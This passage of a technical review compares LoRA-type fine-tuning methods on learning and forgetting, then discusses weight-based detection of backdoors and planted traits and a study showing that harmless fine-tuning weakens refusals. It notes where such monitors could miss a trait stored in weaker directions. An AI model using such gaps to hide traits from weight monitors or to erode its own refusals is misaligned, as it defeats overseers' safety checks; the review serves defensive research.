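Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, asked the same question with better controls. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of either mathematics or Python coding, and gave each method about the same number of trainable parameters. They tried five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, ran each setting with three random seeds, and chose the learning rate using held-out data separate from the final test.

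The measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia documents, multiplied by 1,000 in the figures below. A value of 10 means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability than before fine-tuning, as a geometric average over the text.

The next table shows the coding results. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems with stricter checks than the original versions.

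| Method | Chosen rate, Llama | HumanEval+, Llama | MBPP+, Llama | Rise in loss, Llama | Rise in loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 31.71 | 50.79 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0.0003 | 36.99 | 54.76 | 10.73 | 1.60 |
| DoRA | 0.0003 | 37.80 | 56.08 | 13.51 | 1.89 |
| MiLoRA | 0.0003 | 37.80 | 54.06 | 22.61 | 3.11 |
| PiSSA | 0.0001 | 40.45 | 53.88 | 43.00 | 4.25 |
| OFT | 0.0003 | 39.02 | 54.41 | 25.01 | 2.23 |

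On Llama, loss rose four times as much with PiSSA as with plain LoRA, even though PiSSA's learning rate was a third as high. The standard deviation across seeds was under 1 for both methods, so chance cannot explain the gap. PiSSA did not clearly learn more than plain LoRA. It solved about six more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems but about three fewer of the 378 MBPP+ problems.

The order of the four LoRA-type methods was the same on Qwen, but the differences were very small. Even PiSSA's rise of 4.25 means the model gave the correct token only about 0.4% less probability. Qwen also learned little from this dataset, so its results are limited evidence of how much a model forgets as it learns. It scored 51.22% on HumanEval+ before training, and the best method raised that by 1.4 points, or about two problems.

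Mathematics gives a less tidy picture. The table shows the rise in loss at three sizes, which for the LoRA-type methods were ranks 7, 15 and 30 on Llama and ranks 7, 14 and 28 on Qwen:

| Method | Llama, small | Llama, medium | Llama, large | Qwen, small | Qwen, medium | Qwen, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 28.5 | 37.2 | 48.6 | 23.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| DoRA | 31.4 | 39.4 | 51.2 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
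| MiLoRA | 48.6 | 68.5 | 94.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| PiSSA | 108.4 | 152.1 | 65.0 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| OFT | 37.1 | 74.0 | 36.6 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 8.8 |

Within each column, the five methods' GSM8K accuracies differed by at most 1.7 points, but their forgetting often differed by a factor of three or more. PiSSA forgot more than plain LoRA in seven of the eight coding and mathematics settings. The exception was the smallest size on Qwen, where plain LoRA forgot more than any other method.

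### Tuning for accuracy leaves forgetting partly to chance

That exception comes from the learning rate. On Qwen, the search selected a rate of 0.001 for plain LoRA at rank 7 and 0.00001 at rank 14. Test accuracy was almost the same, 83.07% and 83.22%, but the rise in loss was about twelve times larger at the higher rate. Because accuracy on this task hardly depends on the rate, small random differences in the held-out score can determine which rate is selected, even though the rate heavily affects forgetting.

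PiSSA's results on Llama show a similar effect. The search picked a learning rate of 0.0001 at the medium size and 0.00003 at the large size. The increase in loss was 152.1 at the medium size but only 65.0 at the large size, although the rank had doubled, and accuracy was slightly higher. PiSSA therefore probably forgot more than necessary at the smaller sizes. Li and colleagues chose the lower rate when accuracies tied exactly, but their search could still pick a rate that caused far more forgetting for a tiny gain in accuracy. A stricter rule would be to choose the lowest rate whose accuracy is within random variation of the best.

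Comparing frontiers avoids this problem. A configuration is on the frontier if no other has both higher accuracy and less forgetting. Li and colleagues plotted every complete combination of method, size and learning rate from the mathematics experiments, 89 for Qwen and 90 for Llama. Plain LoRA and DoRA both appeared repeatedly on the shared frontier, and DoRA reached the highest accuracy on both models. OFT had many points on the frontier for Llama. PiSSA had none for either model, so for every PiSSA configuration, another configuration was at least as good on both measures and better on one.

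This is stronger evidence against PiSSA than the selected runs, because it does not depend on which learning rate the experimenters chose. However, the lowest rate in the search was 0.00001, which was also PiSSA's best rate for coding on Qwen. At lower rates, PiSSA might have forgotten less and perhaps reached the frontier.

Li and colleagues also compared the methods at equal learning rates. PiSSA caused the most forgetting in all 39 complete language-model comparisons, and in every individual seed. This result alone would be weak evidence, because PiSSA takes larger steps than plain LoRA at the same learning rate. It adds some support here because the tuned runs and the frontiers show the same pattern.

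The evidence is weaker for the claim that plain LoRA forgets least. Li and colleagues counted 12 settings, eight with language models and four with an image generator, and plain LoRA forgot least in nine. When they chose the learning rate on two seeds and measured forgetting on the third, plain LoRA still forgot least in eight. But in that check, DoRA had a better average rank than plain LoRA on the language models alone. For language models, it seems safest to treat the two as equal in how much they forget.

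### Which of PEFT-Arena's findings survive tuning

PiSSA still shows extra forgetting after tuning, but the effect is milder. None of the tuned PiSSA runs collapsed like the one Huang and colleagues saw on Llama, where the fine-tuned model scored zero on HumanEval. Plain LoRA's apparent disadvantage against DoRA disappears after tuning.

Li and colleagues found that orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) forgot more than plain LoRA in six of their eight language-model settings. Across all 12 of their settings, OFT's average rank for forgetting was 4.58 among six methods, where 1 means the least forgetting. These results don't match the main finding of *PEFT-Arena*, which was that OFT has a general advantage.

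The case for OFT relies on rotations leaving the singular values of W0 unchanged, but a rotation can still change the layer's outputs. For example, if W0 is diag(3,1) and training multiplies it by a quarter turn, the new matrix has rows (0, −3) and (1, 0). Its singular values are still 3 and 1, but it sends the input (1, 0) to (0, 1) instead of (3, 0). OFT normally learns much smaller rotations, but the method doesn't guarantee that old inputs still produce the old outputs.

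Huang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on the general tests before and after training. They aligned the two sets of activations with the best possible rotation and measured the remaining mismatch. In a representative part of the network, it was 0.13 for OFT, 0.18 for LoRA and 0.44 for PiSSA. Across 20 fine-tuned models, the mismatch correlated with forgetting at 0.71. But PiSSA's failed runs probably account for much of that correlation, and a model that answers differently will usually have different activations whatever the cause. The mismatch also doesn't explain smaller differences in forgetting, since LoRA had a larger mismatch than full fine-tuning but forgot less.

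Even within *PEFT-Arena*, OFT's lead depends on its block size. With a block size of 32, the model lost only 2.60 points of general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics. With a block size of 64, it lost 11.00, close to the 12.06 that LoRA lost with a similar number of parameters. Both OFT figures come from single runs, so the small loss at block size 32 may be partly due to luck.

The shared learning rate may also have favoured OFT. In the tuned mathematics experiments on Qwen, the best rates at the two larger model sizes were 0.0003 and 0.0001 for OFT, but 0.00001 and 0.00003 for plain LoRA. *PEFT-Arena* used 0.0002, which is close to OFT's best rates and far above LoRA's. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different data, and the best rate found for plain LoRA at the smallest size was very high.

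VeRA was not among the methods that Li and colleagues tested, so its good retention in *PEFT-Arena* still lacks a tuned comparison.

### How rarely papers document these controls

Problems like those in *PEFT-Arena* are common. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers whose methods appear in a widely used software library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They checked whether at least one main comparison in each paper documented four controls, for both the new method and its main baseline:

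| Control | Papers that document it |
|---|---|
| Repeated training runs, with the variation between them | 9 |
| Choice among at least three learning rates on separate validation data | 7 |
| The learning rates the experimenters considered | 13 |
| Comparable data, amount of training, adapted layers and number of parameters | 25 |

No comparison met all four conditions. Most of the remaining papers do not report enough detail to be judged against them. On the choice of learning rate, 53 papers were unclear and only four clearly departed from the standard. Some of the 53 may report results from properly tuned methods without describing the tuning.

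The set differs from the 64 papers that Lee and colleagues audited with a looser test, so the counts are not directly comparable.

### Starting from the trailing or middle components

Wang and colleagues compared MiLoRA with other methods at a shared learning rate, and results with tuned learning rates support only half of their argument. MiLoRA forgot less than PiSSA in seven of the eight language-model settings, so starting from trailing components does seem safer than starting from leading ones. But it also forgot more than plain LoRA in seven of the eight, with about the same accuracy, so choosing it over plain LoRA probably won't help protect old abilities.

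Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Least but not Last* that PiSSA and MiLoRA both initialise A and B from the wrong components. They generalise the two methods so that A and B can start from any consecutive block of components, with PiSSA as the case where the block begins at the first component and MiLoRA as the case where it ends at the last.

Their main experiments used an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it on 11 smaller image datasets at rank 32, all at a learning rate of 0.00002, and measured forgetting as the fall in ImageNet accuracy. The table shows two of the datasets, with averages over four runs:

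| First component trained | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Forgetting after CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 accuracy | Forgetting after Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PiSSA) | 93.04 | 8.23 | 91.74 | 7.24 |
| 32 | 93.07 | 3.43 | 91.65 | 4.21 |
| 128 | 93.11 | 2.98 | 91.46 | 3.36 |
| 256 | 93.11 | 2.59 | 91.65 | 3.99 |
| 512 | 93.08 | 2.54 | 91.57 | 3.48 |
| 736 (MiLoRA) | 92.95 | 3.39 | 91.83 | 5.81 |
| Plain LoRA | 92.70 | 6.51 | 92.07 | 15.62 |

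Accuracy on the new task was nearly the same whichever components training started from, but forgetting was highest when it started from the first or last components. Quercia and colleagues call this pattern a U-shape, though forgetting rises less at the trailing end. Most of the reduction in forgetting comes from avoiding the first 32 components. The U-shape became more pronounced as training continued, and it also appeared at ranks 8 and 64 and in a larger image model.

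The researchers attribute the extra forgetting to indirect damage to the leading components of the weights. Removing a leading component hurts the old task more than removing a later one, so the leading components need the most protection. Initializing the adapter from the largest or smallest components disturbed the leading ones more than initializing it from the middle. This can happen even with MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest components and freezes the rest, because A and B can turn towards the frozen components during training.

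Averaged over the 11 datasets, plain LoRA caused more forgetting than PiSSA, 8.79 points against 6.45. The order is reversed in language models, so the ranking of methods by forgetting does not carry over from one kind of model to another. The shared learning rate doesn't obviously explain the reversal, because PiSSA takes larger first steps at the same rate and should have caused more forgetting. Plain LoRA may lose its early advantage in long runs, and these lasted 200 epochs, far longer than typical language-model fine-tuning.

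The evidence for language models is weaker. Quercia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with three preset set-ups instead of tuning each method. The first followed the PiSSA paper, with a low learning rate of 0.00002, and the second followed the MiLoRA paper. The third used the PiSSA set-up but raised the learning rate as far as they judged stable, to between 0.0001 and 0.00035 depending on the task. They measured forgetting as the mismatch between the model's predictions before and after training. Lower is better, though the measure cannot reach zero.

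| Method | Set-up | Mathematics accuracy | Forgetting after mathematics | Code accuracy | Forgetting after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiSSA | PiSSA paper | 39.46 | 3.26 | 34.31 | 3.19 |
| PiSSA | High rate | 21.27 | 7.23 | 37.85 | 4.71 |
| Middle components | High rate | 42.49 | 3.64 | 42.41 | 3.70 |
| MiLoRA | High rate | 32.03 | 5.00 | 29.71 | 5.25 |
| MiLoRA | MiLoRA paper | 40.18 | 4.27 | 39.42 | 3.59 |

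At the high learning rate, the middle components were clearly best. But some of the PiSSA and MiLoRA runs failed at that rate because their gradients exploded, and PiSSA's mathematics accuracy had a standard deviation of 22 points. The U-shape in language models therefore partly reflects which methods could train stably at the high rate.

The middle components learned more than PiSSA in its own low-rate set-up, scoring 3 points higher on mathematics and 8 points higher on code, but they also forgot slightly more. These results suggest that the middle components tolerate high rates well. They do not establish that the middle components forget less than plain LoRA or PiSSA when each method uses its best rate.

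### Restricting the update

A starting point only influences where training goes. Some methods restrict the update throughout training, which should protect better against forgetting but may also prevent useful learning.

In the Qwen mathematics experiment of Huang and colleagues, KeepLoRA lost 4.5 fewer points of general ability than plain LoRA and gained 1.9 fewer on mathematics. When trained on medicine, Qwen kept all of its general ability with KeepLoRA, but its medical score ended slightly below its starting value. On Llama, KeepLoRA's mathematics score fell by 12.43 points, compared with 3.56 for plain LoRA, while it preserved only about 4 more points of general ability. Medicine on Llama was the one case where KeepLoRA did better than plain LoRA on both measures. All of these runs used the same learning rate of 0.0002, so plain LoRA at a lower rate might also have forgotten less and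 learned less.

LoRA-Null's second version, which freezes A, is another example, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues included it. How much it reduces learning is uncertain. Tang and colleagues found that freezing a random A lowered plain LoRA's mathematics score, but freezing a well-chosen A may lower it less.

*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) limits the strength of the update instead of its direction. Its method, SCLoRA, writes the update as UΣVᵀ and trains all three parts. It clips each singular value in Σ to between zero and a ceiling taken from the distribution of singular values in W0. If W0 is diag(3,1) and the ceiling is 1, training could add diag(1,0) but not diag(2,0).

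Their theoretical argument starts from the idea that pretraining makes some weights more plausible than others. Near the original weights, a change δ lowers the log of this plausibility by about

½δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the model's predictions are to each change in the weights. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of F, this cost is at least ½λ times the squared size of δ, which equals the sum of the squared singular values of the update. Larger singular values therefore raise the minimum cost.

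The conclusion is sensible, but the bound is weak. The smallest eigenvalue, λ, measures how sensitive the model is to the change that affects it least. In a network with billions of weights, some changes barely affect the predictions, so λ and the lower bound are both close to zero. Clipping also doesn't keep the update away from the leading components, since a small update can lie entirely along one of them.

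Wi and Park report that SCLoRA learns new tasks better than LoRA and several variants while forgetting less. However, their theory implies that anything that keeps the update small should help, including a lower learning rate. Huang and colleagues scaled the updates of finished models back towards zero and found that this often restored general ability while keeping much of the gain on the new task. For OFT on Qwen, weakening the rotation raised the mathematics score from 46.93% to 48.10% and the general ability score from 44.37% to 47.53%. Stopping training early did not achieve the same trade-off. Any method for reducing forgetting should therefore have to beat plain LoRA with its update scaled down after training.

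### Spreading the update over more directions

A different proposal is to use the available rank more evenly. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measure how evenly an update uses its rank with the effective rank. They divide the update's singular values by their sum, compute the entropy of the resulting proportions, and take its exponential. An update of diag(1,1) has an effective rank of 2, while diag(3,1) has one of about 1.75 because one singular value makes up three quarters of the sum.

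They found that plain LoRA's effective rank was far below its nominal rank, especially at high ranks, and added a penalty that pushes training towards a more even spread. They then trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. The table reports perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Training perplexity measures learning, and perplexity on wiki text measures retention.

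| Method | Rank | Training perplexity | Wiki perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4 | 6.10 | 13.62 |
| LoRA | 128 | 4.61 | 14.20 |
| LoRA | 512 | 4.38 | 15.53 |
| LoRA | 896 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA with penalty | 256 | 4.56 | 13.98 |
| LoRA with penalty | 896 | 4.53 | 14.65 |
| PiSSA | 896 | 4.29 | 21.6 |

The penalty seems to reduce forgetting, but much less than the main comparison suggests. That comparison shows a large reduction at rank 896, where plain LoRA is a poor baseline. Plain LoRA did worse on both measures at rank 896 than at rank 512, even though the higher-rank matrices can represent everything that rank-512 matrices can. The training must have suited the higher rank badly, likely because of large steps. The penalty at rank 256 improved training perplexity by only 0.05 and wiki perplexity by 0.22 over plain LoRA at rank 128. At an equal rank of 512, a weaker penalty lowered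 wiki perplexity by 1.04 with almost no change in learning.

The PiSSA comparison cannot test whether training the leading components causes forgetting. The matrices in this experiment have a maximum rank of 896, so PiSSA at rank 896 puts all of W0 into A and B and leaves a residual matrix of zero. MiLoRA would start from the same components. PiSSA's results were also mixed, because it predicted wiki text worse than plain LoRA did but predicted general program code better.

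Ordinary LoRA at lower ranks is a more useful comparison for judging VeRA's retention. VeRA and two other methods with very few trainable parameters kept wiki perplexity between 13.0 and 13.2, but their training perplexity stayed between 9.7 and 11.5. Ordinary LoRA at rank 4 lowered training perplexity to 6.10 and raised wiki perplexity by about half a point.

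## What the trained weights show

With tuned learning rates, the variants reach similar accuracy but cause different amounts of forgetting, so two variants with equal scores can have changed the model differently. Researchers have compared these changes by looking for new, strong directions in the trained matrices and by restoring parts of the original matrices. PiSSA differs noticeably from the other variants in these tests, but the results also depend heavily on the base model, the rank and the learning rate.

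### Intruder dimensions

An intruder dimension is a strong singular direction in a trained weight matrix that resembles none of the directions in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues measure resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the original matrix, W0, and of the trained matrix, W0 + sBA.
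2. Take the output directions with the largest singular values in the trained matrix, usually the top ten.
3. Compare each one with every output direction of W0, ignoring the sign.
4. Count it as an intruder if even its highest similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5.
5. Repeat this for every weight matrix and add up the counts.

A new direction can have low similarity to every original direction, even though the original directions span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the axes has a similarity of only 1/64 to each. This can't happen in two dimensions, where any vector has a similarity of at least 0.71 to one of two perpendicular axes.

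For example, suppose a 16 by 16 matrix has the coordinate axes as its singular directions and singular values spaced evenly between 0 and 3. Let v be the vector with 1/4 in every entry. Adding the rank-1 update 10vvᵀ gives the matrix a new leading direction close to v, which is an intruder because its similarity to each original direction is only between 0.2 and 0.3. Adding 0.1vvᵀ instead would only tilt the original directions slightly.

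*VeFA* (2025) objects that reordering a network's neurons can change cosine similarity without changing the function the network computes. This seems a minor problem here, because fine-tuning starts from W0 and is unlikely to reorder its neurons.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B after LoRA training at ranks up to 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning. These are high-ranking singular vectors unlike any in the pretrained weights. LoRA at rank 2,048 produced none when the model was trained on mathematics. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning also appeared in RoBERTa-base models with similar accuracy, so the two methods can perform similarly with structurally different weights.

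Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain the contrast by how widely each method spreads its changes. LoRA concentrates them in at most r directions. Full fine-tuning spread them over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, leaving each too weak to become an intruder. For a square matrix with singular values σᵢ, their theory predicts an intruder once the largest singular value of sBA exceeds

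1/φ, where φ is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²)

and z is slightly above the largest σᵢ. If z is 4 and almost all the singular values are 2, φ is about 4/(16 − 4), or 1/3, and the threshold is about 3. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of the matrices. It assumes that the update points in random directions relative to W0, which is a doubtful assumption for PiSSA.

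### Whether intruders cause forgetting

When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base at several learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and test accuracy.

To test for a causal link, they shrank the strongest intruder in each trained matrix. If its singular value is σ and its output and input directions are u and v, the edited matrix is

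W0 + sBA + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table shows the effect of halving it in Llama-2-7B, as a percentage of the fine-tuned model's accuracy and of the forgetting that fine-tuning caused:

| Training data | Rank | Change in test accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Mathematics | 64 | −4.4% | −22.3% |
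| Mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |
| Code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Forgetting fell in every case, usually by much more than accuracy did. Shuttleworth and colleagues call the accuracy loss minimal, which is fair for rank 256 but less so for mathematics at rank 16.

As a control, they shrank a neighbouring original direction in the RoBERTa models, and forgetting increased. So shrinking a strong direction doesn't always reduce forgetting. But the control does not show that intruders cause more forgetting than the rest of the LoRA update, since Huang and colleagues also reduced forgetting by scaling down whole updates.

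Xie and Alanwar provide a better test of this. They strengthened the update only in matrices that their theory placed above the intruder threshold, or only in those below it, and kept the total size of the change equal. In Mistral-7B, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 in the first case and to 39 in the second. The location of an update therefore matters as well as its size. However, these updates were twice as strong as the ones training had produced, and the difference between the two cases was only about 1.5-fold in Qwen and Llama.

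Intruders cannot be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning produces almost none and usually causes more forgetting than LoRA. Counting intruders might help a researcher choose between two LoRA runs, but not between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Alpha and the learning rate

A poor choice of settings can make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning. This happened at high learning rates in the RoBERTa-base experiments, where LoRA runs at different rates had similar accuracy after five epochs but very different numbers of intruder dimensions.

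The choice of alpha had a similar effect. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared setting alpha to twice the rank with fixing it at 8. Accuracy was about the same, but at high ranks the fixed alpha produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. This is surprising at first because a smaller alpha should make the update smaller.

The learning rate may explain the difference. In the runs with alpha at twice the rank, the researchers kept alpha times the learning rate constant. If they did the same with alpha at 8, the learning rate at rank 64 was 16 times higher than in the matching run with alpha at 128. Under Adam, both runs would initially change the model at the same speed, but A would move away from its random start 16 times as fast. In another of their experiments, freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the number of intruders, which fits this explanation.

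When RoBERTa-base was trained with LoRA on six tasks in turn, with the update merged into the model after each task, each task added new intruder dimensions. The model lost its earlier abilities faster than it did with full fine-tuning, the reverse of the BERT result described earlier. A single fine-tuning run may therefore be a poor guide to what a model trained with LoRA forgets over a long sequence of tasks.

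### Intruders in the variants

In an appendix, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in all four variants they checked: LoRA+, PiSSA, VeRA and AdaLoRA, which adjusts how much rank each matrix gets. LoRA+ closely resembled plain LoRA at rank 1, while PiSSA had many intruders. At rank 64, the variants tended to have very few.

Shuttleworth and colleagues acknowledge that these results are preliminary. They used only RoBERTa-base on one task, with each method's default settings, and did not test whether shrinking the variants' intruders reduced forgetting. They suggest that PiSSA produces many intruders because it directly trains the singular directions, but its larger steps could also be responsible. Xie and Alanwar found that artificial updates along W0's leading directions created no intruders at any strength, so PiSSA's starting directions alone may not explain why it produces so many.

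Xie and Alanwar trained plain LoRA, DoRA and rsLoRA on mathematics in larger models, at rank 64 and one shared learning rate. The table shows the share of weight matrices with an intruder:

| Model | Plain LoRA | DoRA | rsLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 64% | 96% |

DoRA's results were almost identical to plain LoRA's. The high figures for rsLoRA probably reflect its scaling factor, which was 16 in these runs versus 2 for plain LoRA. The learning rate had an equally large effect. For plain LoRA at rank 256 on Mistral-7B, the share rose from 0% at a rate of 0.000025 to 27% at 0.0001 and 91% at 0.0002. Each figure comes from one run, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. A researcher who found more intruders with one variant than another would first need to rule out a difference in step size.

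### Putting the original components back

After their tuned comparison of forgetting, Li and colleagues edited the trained models to find which components held the new learning. They first restored all the original singular values but kept the trained directions. Mathematics accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points in any of the 108 models, so nearly all the learning lay in the directions. Intruders remain after this edit, because each one keeps its direction and takes the original singular value at its position in the order.

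They then divided the components of each matrix into leading, middle and trailing thirds. To restore one third, they put back its original directions and kept the trained directions in the other two, using the original singular values throughout. In diag(3,1), for example, restoring the leading component would put diag(3,0) back and leave the trained version of the trailing one. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, each third contains about 1,365 components, far more than the 30 at most that PiSSA started from in these experiments.

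Restoring the leading third reduced forgetting the most, on average across seeds, for every model, rank and method, including MiLoRA, which starts from the trailing components. The size of the edit doesn't explain this pattern, because in 14 of the language-model settings restoring another third changed the weights more, yet restoring the leading third still reduced forgetting the most.

The effect on mathematics accuracy varied much more. The table shows the change in percentage points after restoring the leading third, at ranks 7, 14 and 28 on Qwen2.5-7B and 7, 15 and 30 on Llama-3.1-8B:

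| Method | Qwen, small | Qwen, medium | Qwen, large | Llama, small | Llama, medium | Llama, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −82.0 | −49.7 | −1.0 | −48.2 | −34.7 | −27.4 |
| DoRA | +0.1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −45.4 | −42.1 | −27.0 |
| MiLoRA | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −11.9 | −7.6 | −5.8 |
| PiSSA | −86.5 | −86.4 | −87.3 | −70.8 | −71.0 | −71.2 |

At the largest rank, PiSSA lost 87 points on Qwen and 71 on Llama, while LoRA and DoRA each lost about 27 points on Llama and 1 point or less on Qwen. However, plain LoRA lost 50 and 82 points on Qwen at the two lower ranks, so it clearly differed from PiSSA on that model only at the largest rank.

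Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the trained leading third and restoring the rest, and got similar results. PiSSA stayed within 1 point of its full accuracy in every run, which it never did when they kept only the other two thirds. For plain LoRA on Qwen, the leading third alone was enough at rank 7, neither part was enough at rank 14, and either part was enough at rank 28. When they restored the trailing third, MiLoRA on Qwen lost 60 points at rank 7, 55 at rank 14, and about 1 at rank 28.

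What a model learns with PiSSA is therefore consistently in the leading components, while the location varies for the other methods. The results also suggest that starting directions can have a lasting effect, since the learned changes stayed in them with PiSSA and sometimes with MiLoRA. The edits are better evidence than the concentration Zhang and colleagues reported, because they compare the trained model with the original weights and measure the effect on its answers.

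The fall of 87 points, to about 4%, may mostly show that the edited model had stopped giving answers in the form the scoring program expected, rather than how much mathematics the leading components contain. Plain LoRA at rank 14 changed Qwen's weights by only 0.15% of their size and scored about 92% on the same problems, so Qwen probably knew most of the mathematics already. Restoring PiSSA's leading third also removed nearly all of its forgetting, which suggests that the edited model was close to the original.

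### Looking for a trait inside an adapter

Neither Shuttleworth and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured refusals, harmful answers or planted traits. Where the weights change also does not determine how a model behaves. Models trained with PiSSA and plain LoRA can change in different components and still solve about the same number of problems. Two models could likewise show the same harmful trait even if training changed different components in each.

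But where a variant stores a trait matters to researchers who search the weights for it instead of testing the model's responses. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) decomposes the difference between the trained and original weights and uses its strongest output directions to monitor new behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates such directions into tokens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. It keeps only the four strongest directions of each matrix it examines, so it could miss a trait that a variant stores in weaker ones.

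To see what PiSSA training changed, a researcher must subtract BA's starting value before decomposing it, because BA starts with part of the original model's weights. Suppose BA starts as diag(3, 0) and training changes its top row to (3, 0.5). The leading input direction of the trained BA is still close to (1, 0), which comes from the original model. Subtracting the starting value leaves only the 0.5, whose input direction is (0, 1). With DoRA, BA alone is also misleading because it omits the trained column lengths.

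Some evidence suggests that the difference in weights remains informative across methods. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that links images with text, after fine-tuning it to classify flowers, pets and birds. The singular directions of the full weights hardly changed under any of the adaptation methods tested, but most of the leading directions of the difference matched the new subject. This is only mildly reassuring for safety work, because flowers and birds are much easier to recognise in a list of concepts than a tendency to deceive.

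Whether editing the weights removes a trait may depend more on the variant. Restoring the leading third of a PiSSA model's components might remove a planted trait only by undoing almost all the fine-tuning. The same edit could leave the trait in a low-rank MiLoRA model, because the trailing components may hold it. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a defence against backdoored adapters, was evaluated on plain LoRA, DoRA and LoRI-D, a variant that freezes A. None of these starts from components of W0, so success on all three would not show that the defence works on PiSSA or MiLoRA.

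## Safety experiments that compare variants directly

Researchers cannot tell from changes in the weights how often a model will answer a harmful request, so they also need to compare how fine-tuned models behave. In the main comparison of this kind, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals under plain LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA. The size of the effect varied, and the ranking of the methods changed with the base model, the rank and the training data. Most direct comparisons also used the same learning rate for every method, which tends to put PiSSA at a disadvantage.

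### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers that contains no harmful material. Each run lasted one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0002. The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and a classifier called Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled each response safe or unsafe. The table gives the harmful rates in per cent:

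| Model | Rank | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 16 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 31.7 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 32 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 25.3 | 35.7 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 16 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 32 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 16.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 16 | 1.4 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 32 | 1.4 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
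| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 16 | 47.8 | 82.5 | 64.5 | 83.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 32 | 47.8 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 86.9 |

Plain LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA all raised the harmful rate in every row, so harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals with any of the three. PiSSA's rate was higher than plain LoRA's in all eight rows, by 5.2 points on average. DoRA's rate was lower than plain LoRA's in four rows, higher in three and equal in one.

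Many of these gaps are small for a test of this size. The researchers tested on the 30% of AdvBench that they had not used to build their own method. AdvBench has 520 requests, which would leave 156 for testing, but they describe the other 70% as around 300 requests, which implies about 130. Most of the reported percentages fit a test set of 138. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of n requests, the standard error of that share is

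√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of plain LoRA's 23.7% on Llama-2-chat-7B is about 3.6 points with 138 requests, and it hardly changes with 130 or 156. PiSSA's 31.7% is 8 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.4 points, so the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The true error is probably a little smaller because both models answered the same requests. On Mistral at rank 16, the gap between PiSSA and plain LoRA is about one request.

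PiSSA had the higher rate in all eight rows, which is better evidence than any single gap. If the two methods were equally harmful and the rows were independent, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of this happening. The rows are not independent, since they share the same test requests and each model appears twice, but PiSSA probably still weakened refusals more in this experiment.

The learning rate may have caused that, since PiSSA usually does best at a lower rate than plain LoRA, and 0.0002 is ten times the rate Meng and colleagues used for it. Li and colleagues also did not report how well each model learned to follow the Alpaca instructions, so we can't compare refusals between models that followed them equally well. Repeating the PiSSA runs at a few lower rates would show how much of the gap remains.

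DoRA's largest difference from plain LoRA, 18 points on Mistral at rank 16, is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of test requests. But the standard error does not include how much the harmful rate would vary between training runs with different random seeds. At rank 32 the gap was only 5 points, and plain LoRA's own rate on Mistral differed by almost 11 points between the two ranks.

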